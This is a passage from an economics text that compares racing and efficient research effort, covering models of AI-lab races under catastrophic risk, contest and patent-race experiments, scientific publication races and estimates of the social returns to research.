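| 5 | 0.411 | 0.136 | 0.275 | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.121 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.276 |

The rivals and the planner both slow down when the possible disaster is worse. The gap between the rivals' effort and the planner's narrows, but the lost value more than doubles, because each unit of excess effort now adds to the danger as well as using up resources.

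Rivals also work too hard because each ignores the danger its effort poses to the other. At L = 5, the marginal value of effort is 0.589 lower for the planner than for the developer. Business stealing accounts for 0.165 of this gap, and the danger to the rival accounts for 0.424. At L = 1, business stealing is the larger part, accounting for 0.255, while the danger to the rival accounts for 0.149.

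In some models, the size of the disaster doesn't deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies when players deploy a dangerous technology. A catastrophe harms every player whoever moves first, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving now with letting its rival move. In the running example the loss doesn't cancel, because a developer that slows down makes the disaster less likely. Whether fear of disaster restrains rivals depends on how much one of them can reduce the risk by holding back alone.

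### The value of a month

Gan calculates how much safety that is in his model of three AI laboratories. They pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a constant share x of its computing power into making AI more capable, which fixes its arrival date T(x) without any luck. A laboratory that gets through the period has an enterprise value of B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Laboratory n's expected payoff is

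Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rT(xₙ)) × (B + pₙΠ).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. H is the cumulative hazard, and each of the N laboratories contributes 1/N of it. The second factor discounts the payoff, and pₙ is the chance of winning the prize. Gan uses a difference-form contest in arrival dates, so each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

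Gan then asks how much hazard a month of delay removes. If a little more research adds H′ to the cumulative hazard and saves τ months, the value of a month is

M = H′/τ.

Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level, but it also prolongs the danger. When laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, the extra learning from a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108, and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026, for a net reduction of about 0.083. (Gan calls this net reduction V, but here V is the planner's value.)

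If a common rule delays every laboratory by a month, the laboratories gain M in safety and lose r through discounting. The best rule for them therefore lengthens the delay until M falls to r.

A laboratory that waits alone makes only its own research safer, so the cumulative hazard falls by just M/N. It still loses r through discounting, and its chance of the prize falls too, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the laboratories' total value. It accepts the delay only if M/N is at least as large as these two losses together. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle

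M ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan assumes three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a π of one half, which gives a hurdle of 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle. Another 0.50 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, in which each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, which is again business stealing.

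Gan assumed that racing laboratories devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the 7.5 isn't a finding about real laboratories. But the calculation does show that discounting and the hazard externality, which total 0.75%, can't explain such a fast race if a month of delay is worth 8.3%.

### Which force explains the gap?

Gan compares the race with cases in which one or both forces are absent. The arrival time in the second row follows from his formula.

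| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Months to arrival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share of this reduction that the contest seems to explain depends on whether we remove the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the reduction. If we remove the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or only 39% of the reduction.

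Both calculations are correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Removing either force first also removes the extra effect it had through the other, so the share of the gap due to the contest depends on the order. Gan also reports the average over the two orders, 65%, but this is a convention for dividing the joint effect and doesn't measure what either policy would achieve by itself.

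The figures also depend heavily on the assumed danger. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a full-speed race. But if the chance at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the 50% share he assumes.

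The extreme slowness of the common rule also deserves caution. Under the rule, laboratories would put less than a thousandth of their computing power into capability research for almost six years. The payoff leaves out both users and the revenue earned before the technology arrives. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

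Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less. If one adopts the 0.06% share alone, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would lower it to 4%.

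In this model, publishing all research immediately would work as well as the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, and each one's work would shift both everyone's arrival date and the shared danger, so the hurdle would fall to r. Gan notes that real releases come late and omit some research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe in a race rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. These figures assume that each added laboratory brings its own computing power but that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may slow down as rivals are added, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

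In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that a fixed pool of resources is divided among the firms. Each firm splits its share between safety and speed, and spending more on speed raises its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

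They also find a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that leaves the race still suffers any disaster its rivals cause, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work. The arms race had the same trap, but here the disaster harms the winner as well as its rivals.

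Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they make it safer when firms are few and more dangerous when firms are many. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Restraint by a single firm is more promising in this model than in Gan's. If a firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its rivals slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with B, and otherwise they speed up.

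More competitors can even reduce the danger. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), the danger also requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels are possible. Whether more rivals mean more danger thus depends on how a model describes the contest.

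### Knowing when to stop

Rivals who can see each other may stop of their own accord. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears when both have stopped. Each firm earns a continuing profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

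Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it expected its rival's technology to stay at its current level. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects to keep any customers it wins by moving ahead. If even this firm would stop, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

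In one example, better technology raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3 and also wins customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. Two firms that could commit to a common stopping point would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after 1.0 unit of time, because the customers they won from each other would cancel out and only the market's growth would matter. A firm that thinks its rival is frozen also counts the customers it expects to gain, at a rate of 0.5, and continues until the hazard reaches 0.8.

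| Stopping point | Time | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

Every equilibrium in this example therefore goes too far, even by the firms' own standards. But none goes on forever.

Firms can overshoot the upper limit if they learn of each other's decisions late. A firm that stops first then falls behind, and the danger continues until its rival notices, so each firm would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, racing until the disaster happens is an equilibrium. If the delay is short enough and profits meet a further condition, firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, and the expected overshoot is at most an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

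Doubt about the rival has similar effects. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. In a special case with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race to disaster if they consider this likely enough. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help at moderate levels of trust, because it also means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

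### Pacing instead of stopping

In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety improves over time, at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Firms can therefore avoid all danger by pacing themselves, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

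Suppose full-speed work raises a firm's profit by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 5%. Suppose also that g is one half, the discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Each firm's profit then grows 5% a year if both race and 2.5% if both pace. The extra growth is worth the danger to them only if the hazard is below 2.5% a year. Below that level, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium.

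If the hazard is above 5% a year, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down would gain by pacing for a while. Between 2.5% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 4%, pacing is worth 13.3 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing is worth 11.1 times. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and still faces the danger from its rival's racing.

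More danger therefore makes it easier for firms to cooperate in this model. This doesn't contradict the result that catastrophe costs cancel out, since here a leader that slows down reduces the danger. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, partly because firms give up less growth while waiting for it. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.5% and 1%. Firms still race when the hazard is below 0.5%, but pacing might still be efficient, because firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to others.

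Pacing also requires firms to know what their rivals are building. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can race in secret and gain a lead before its rival responds. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms can sustain pacing with a deployment lag of up to 11.3 years at a hazard of 4%, but only up to 2.9 years at 3%. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the time before rivals find out.

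### Waiting for someone else to take the risk

Danger can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that decide whether to release a technology now or test it first and perhaps release it later. If a technology is unsafe, it causes harm, and the firm pays only part of the damages and withdraws it after one period. A firm that releases early gets a larger market share if its technology is safe. But it bears the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe, and its rival can learn from the result if the two technologies are similar.

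Suppose that a safe technology earns 1 per period across the whole market, while an unsafe one causes 4 in damages. Two firms' technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 22%, and tests reveal perfectly whether they are. The two periods count equally, and a firm that releases before its rival keeps 65% of the market after the rival enters. If both firms wait for the tests, each expects 0.39. But a firm whose rival waits can expect 0.41 by releasing early, so both release early, and each expects only 0.34.

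Now suppose the chance is 30% and tests reveal nothing. If both firms release early, they share the damages and each expects to gain 0.10. If only one does, it bears all the damages and must later share the market, so it expects to lose 0.045. The firm that waits expects to gain 0.245, which is more than it would get by also releasing early. Neither firm therefore releases the technology. This resembles the earlier case in which the loser could copy the winner, except that here the rival copies knowledge about safety.

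In the full model, as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms first release it too early, then too late or not at all, and finally stay out when this is also best for them jointly. These comparisons use the firms' joint profit. To align that with social welfare, Choi and colleagues would set the firm's liability at

L = D / (1 + C),

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers when the firm's own profit is 1. If a firm keeps a quarter of the benefits, it should pay a quarter of the harm. This rule gives the right incentive to a monopolist, but two rivals may still release too early to gain market share or too late because each hopes to learn from the other.

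### Does equal effort stay efficient?

Equal effort is still best when the running example includes a disaster hazard. Each developer's danger rises with the square of its effort, so the earlier argument for equal shares applies to danger as well as cost. With L at 5, the race is worth 0.464 to the planner with one developer and 0.576 with two, so the second developer adds 0.112, compared with 0.088 without the hazard. Equal shares would also be efficient if only the faster developer created danger, because the slower one could then match its speed without adding danger.

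This result requires the second developer to bring the breakthrough forward. In Gan's model a second laboratory doesn't, because arrival dates involve no luck and identical laboratories all arrive on the same day. If two of the three closed and the danger from the third stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 37% at full speed, and from 6% to 2% at the pace of the common rule. A planner who cared only about when the technology first arrives would use one laboratory. Gan's joint payoff counts the enterprise value of all three, so closing two would lose some of that value. He doesn't look for the best unequal plan, so his common rule is the best equal share but may not be the best allocation.

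In the two-step race, the planner gave most of the work to the leader. If danger depends only on the most advanced technology, the planner has a reason to give most of the work to the laggard instead. The laggard can work at full speed without adding danger until it catches up, while the leader waits for safety to improve. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave this way in the pacing equilibrium, provided that the leader isn't too far beyond what is safe.

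With the profit figures used above, this also raises the firms' combined profit once the laggard has caught up, as long as the lead is less than about 9.6 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, the leader loses more than the laggard gains. The laggard's progress adds to profit because each firm earns money from its own technology. In a race for a single prize, catching up earns nothing by itself, so the planner would have to weigh the laggard's safe work against the leader's more dangerous work, which could finish the technology sooner.

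## What do experiments and data show about effort in real races?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize and the cost of effort, so they can calculate both equilibrium and efficient effort and compare them with what people do. Field data come from real research but usually lack at least one quantity needed for the calculation.

### Spending more than the equilibrium

Most contest experiments use Tullock's formula. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, traces them to a 1989 study by Millner and Pratt. Their subjects competed in pairs for $8. In equilibrium each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

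Later experiments repeated this result. Of the 30 studies that Sheremeta surveys, 28 found significant overspending, by between 10% and 256% of the equilibrium amount, with a median of 72%. Effort in these contests decides only who wins, so the efficient amount is zero, and subjects exceed it by even more than the theory predicts. In equilibrium, four contestants would together spend 75% of the prize. Spending 72% more would bring the total to 129% of the prize, and in several studies subjects did lose money on average.

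Overspending doesn't occur in every type of contest. In a rank-order tournament, luck adds to or subtracts from each contestant's effort, and the highest total wins. Sheremeta reports that average effort in experiments with these tournaments is close to equilibrium.

Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed Sheremeta's data. Each additional contestant raises overspending by about 20 percentage points. Overspending is also about 45 points higher when subjects play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that inexperience is part of the explanation. They warn that they could not weight the studies by size or precision, and all the studies come from five Western countries. A firm may also race for a particular technology only once, but it has more at stake and more time to think than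 these subjects.

### Mistakes or a taste for winning?

One explanation is that people make mistakes and have more room to spend too much than too little. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four subjects competed for a prize of 120, with an equilibrium effort of 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average when they could spend up to 60, but only 21.0 when the limit was 40, still well above the equilibrium. Sheremeta notes that the lower limit also made the subjects poorer, which may have made them more careful.

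A contestant that overspends alone also loses only part of its profit. If the other three contestants choose the equilibrium effort, the fourth can spend 72% too much and still expect about two thirds of its equilibrium profit. In the running example, a developer that made the same mistake would keep about four fifths of its equilibrium profit. But if both developers made it, each would choose an effort of 1.20 instead of 0.696, and the race would be worth 0.385 instead of 0.608.

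Some people also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of them spent money on it. Those subjects also tended to spend more when the prize had value. Some may have bid on the worthless prize because they thought the experimenter expected it. In another study that Sheremeta describes, 67% of subjects behaved as if they cared about earning more than their rivals. If firms or scientists value winning itself, then winning is worth more to them than the money, and a planner would have to decide whether to count that pleasure as social value.

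Another theory is that people overestimate small chances of winning. This explains overspending in large contests but predicts too little spending in those with only two contestants.

The running example assumes convex costs, which make high effort expensive. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, tested whether such costs reduce overspending when groups of four compete for a prize of 80. Effort e cost either e or e²/30, and the equilibrium effort was 15 in both cases. Convex costs reduced overspending when subjects shared the prize in proportion to their efforts, but not when one winner took everything, as in a patent race. They discouraged very high effort but also made low effort cheap. With linear costs, 8 of the 36 subjects had practically stopped competing by the second half of the experiment, while with convex costs most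 chose efforts between 20 and 30.

Identical contestants in these experiments also choose very different efforts, whereas equilibrium effort is the same for all of them. With convex costs, this variation is wasteful in itself, because the same total effort would cost less if split equally.

People can come close to the efficient result if they have a way to coordinate. Sheremeta reports that two contestants who can talk to each other usually agree on efforts near zero. In other experiments, subjects often settled the contest with a coin flip, even when the flip wasn't binding.

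### Patent races in the laboratory

A patent race lasts for many rounds, so subjects can respond to being ahead or behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 subjects in Montreal run 470 races in pairs. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both players bought points in the same round, each received an extra point, much as laboratories may learn from each other's work. Progress did not depend on luck, and players lost nothing by delaying.

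Some races started with a tie and others with one player two or four points ahead. In half of the races, both players started eight points closer to the finish. In equilibrium, tied players both buy two points in every round. A player who is at least two points behind gives up, and the leader then buys points at the cheap rate of one per round. Equilibrium play is therefore efficient if the race starts with such a lead, but not if it starts with a tie. From a tie at zero, the two players spend a total of 9.6 in equilibrium, although 3.2 would be enough to win the prize.

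About 62% of the subjects' choices matched the equilibrium. As predicted, effort was highest among tied players and lowest among laggards, but laggards persisted much more than predicted. When they were two points behind, they gave up in only 21% of cases and bought two points in 61%. Leaders responded by buying two points in 73% of cases. Even at four points behind, only about half of the laggards gave up. Their persistence rarely led to a win, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

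The table shows how much of the efficient joint payoff the players lost.

| Start of the race | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long race, tied | 38% | 27.1% |
| Long race, two points ahead | 0% | 20.2% |
| Long race, four points ahead | 0% | 13.6% |
| Short race, tied | 17% | 14.4% |
| Short race, two points ahead | 0% | 10% |
| Short race, four points ahead | 0% | 6% |

The subjects' effort matched neither the efficient level nor the equilibrium level. In races that started with a tie, they wasted less effort than the equilibrium predicts, probably because one player often got ahead and competition then eased. In races that started with a lead, they wasted a good deal of effort, although the theory predicts no waste. Subjects moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of each session. Such learning reduces waste when one player is ahead but can increase it in a tied race.

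An earlier experiment by the economist Daniel Zizzo tested the model of Harris and Vickers, in which luck affects every step. Leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied competitors invested more near the end, but subjects generally invested more as they made progress, so this may not have been a response to the tie.

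Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with a series of prizes and no fixed end. In theory, small changes in costs and prizes determine whether rivals keep competing or one becomes a permanent leader. Subjects were much less sensitive to these changes, and most races tended towards a permanent leader. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, fitted the results better than exact equilibrium. In the 2008 version of the paper, the same model largely explains why investment was highest when rivals were close, with little need to assume that subjects enjoyed the rivalry.

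Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Damiano Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate. Tied players were at first more likely to cooperate than players who were ahead or behind, but they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. An agreement to go slowly may therefore be easiest to reach at the start of a race and hardest to keep near the end.

The experiments with a single fixed prize test only part of the comparison between rivals and a planner, because an earlier win had no extra social value and the planner's only aim was to save money. In the running example, the planner also wants the technology soon, and these experiments can't show how well rivals balance speed against cost.

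### Scientists racing to publish

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competitors, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause.

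Rushing can therefore make the breakthrough worse as well as more expensive, and the running example leaves out this loss of quality. If later teams have to redo a rushed structure, society also gains less from getting it early. But the archive doesn't record how much a month of delay would have hurt other researchers, or when a structure would have appeared without rivals. The result is good evidence that competition affects speed and quality, but it doesn't show how large the effort gap is.

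In *Scooped!* (2025), the same economists compared teams that won such races with teams that lost. The losers' papers received about 45% of the two teams' combined citations, so these races were far from winner-take-all. If the developers in the running example divided the social value the same way, each would work at 0.191, less than the efficient 0.270. But scientists compete for more than citations, and those Hill and Stein surveyed expected a larger loss from coming second than the data showed.

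### Too many researchers on the best problems

The most promising structures attracted the most rivals, and *On the Direction of Innovation*, by Hopenhayn and Squintani, argues that this happens across research as a whole. Its model has a fixed number of researchers, so there can't be too much research overall, but too many of them choose the most rewarding problems, which leaves too few for the rest.

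For example, suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 1.5 or on one worth 1. A single researcher has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If both work on the better problem, each expects 0.563, which is more than the 0.5 either would expect from switching to the other problem. So both choose the better problem, and their total expected value is 1.125. If they worked on different problems, the total would be 1.25. Of the 0.563 that the second researcher expects from joining the first on the better problem, only 0.375 is added value, and the other 0.188 is taken from what the first would have expected alone.

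Two further forces make the crowding worse over time. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend effort moving to another. Competitors also see no advantage in leaving a good problem for later, because others will have crowded into it by then. A planner would be in less of a hurry, because a good problem keeps its value until someone solves it.

In the paper's rough calculations, these forces can matter far more than crowding at a single moment, and the losses can be very large. The calculations illustrate the model and don't measure actual waste. The paper mentions the surge of patents in computing and electronics after 1995 and the dot-com bubble as possible examples, but a surge could also be the right response to new opportunities. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how much the last researcher to join added.

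Stronger patents wouldn't solve this problem, because they reward researchers only after a discovery, while the crowding comes from open access to unsolved problems. Barzel's proposal to grant exclusive rights to develop a technology addresses the crowding more directly. The paper suggests subsidies for less profitable lines of research.

### What society gets from a dollar of research

Firms can put too much research into some problems and still do too little overall. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research returned 55.0% to society and 20.7% to the firm that paid for it. An update by Lucking and colleagues in 2019 put the two returns at 57.7% and 13.6%. Both studies account for the business that firms take from each other, but find that the knowledge other firms gain is worth more. A firm invests until its own return just covers its costs, so a much higher social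 return means more research would be worthwhile.

Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, disputes how these studies treat business stealing, which they count as a transfer of output from rivals to the innovator that leaves society's total unchanged. But firms charge different markups (ratios of price to marginal cost). Suppose a worker earns 100. The worker produces output worth 120 at a firm with a markup of 1.2 and output worth 150 at a firm with a markup of 1.5. If the first firm innovates and hires the worker away from the second, society loses 30. This loss does not affect the innovator's profit.

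Okumura divides the difference between the two gains from an innovation, which economists call a wedge, into four parts:

social gain − private gain = (T − P) + S + A − I.

T is what the better technology would be worth to society if every firm kept using the same inputs, and P is the innovator's cost saving. S is the value of technological improvements at other firms. A is the gain or loss from moving workers and other inputs between firms with different markups. I is how much the innovator's profit changes when other firms' responses change prices.

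For American public firms in 2015, T exceeds P by 14% or 26% on average, depending on how one measures markups. A can be positive or negative. If firms compete by choosing quantities, A is larger than a tenth of the private return for innovators that account for 56% of sales. Innovators with less than 5% of their market usually have lower markups than their rivals, so they tend to draw workers away from more valuable uses.

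Using Bloom and colleagues' spillover estimates, Okumura finds that the social return to patenting firms' research is 6.24 times the private return. The older method gives a ratio of 2.62 for the same economy. The increase comes mainly from a lower private return, not from larger spillovers, because the older method credits the innovator with the full price of the output its rivals lose.

The conclusion that there is too little research depends heavily on the spillovers. With spillovers, 99.7% of the research spending by the firms that generate them is worth more than it costs society. Without them, 97% of the research spending by innovators with less than 5% of their market would not be worth more than its cost to society if firms compete in quantities, and 91% would not be if they compete in prices.

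Okumura's wedge compares the returns to a firm's innovation, while the effort gap compares two levels of effort. Okumura's model also assumes a fixed set of firms and products, so an innovator lowers its own costs or improves its own product. The model doesn't include races in which several firms try to be first with the same new product.

### Too little research, but too much racing

Effort can be excessive in particular races even when the average social return to research exceeds the private return. Suppose an economy has five lines of research with one developer each, and one race between two developers. Each line and the race has a social value of 1 and the costs of the running example. A lone developer keeps only a quarter of the social value, while the winner of the race keeps all of it.

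| | Actual total effort | Efficient total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Five quiet lines | 0.725 | 1.791 |
| One race | 1.392 | 0.540 |
| Whole economy | 2.116 | 2.332 |

The economy does about 9% too little research in total, although the race has more than twice the efficient effort. A subsidy that doubled every winner's reward would add 0.344 to the combined value of the five quiet lines but reduce the value of the race by 0.302, cancelling nearly all of the gain. Subsidizing only the quiet lines would avoid this loss, but the authority would have to know which lines are races.

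Bloom and colleagues estimate the return on an additional dollar of research, which is the right kind of figure for deciding whether to spend more. But their estimate covers firms' whole research programmes and doesn't separate races from other projects.

Measuring the gap in a particular race requires knowing how costs rise with effort, what the breakthrough is worth to everyone, and when it would have arrived with less effort. Suppose that, in the running example, an observer knew the social value and the prize, and saw that two rivals each spent 0.242 a year and had an arrival rate of 0.696. If all the spending rises with the square of effort, efficient effort is 0.270. If 0.05 of it is overhead that each laboratory pays however hard it works, the same observations imply a steeper cost curve and an efficient effort of 0.424. The effort gap then falls from 0.426 to 0.272, and the lost value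 from 0.121 to 0.064.

Both calculations also assume that the rivals are in equilibrium, which lets the observer infer the cost of a little more effort from the prize. If real developers overspend as laboratory subjects do, the observer overestimates how productive their last unit of effort is.
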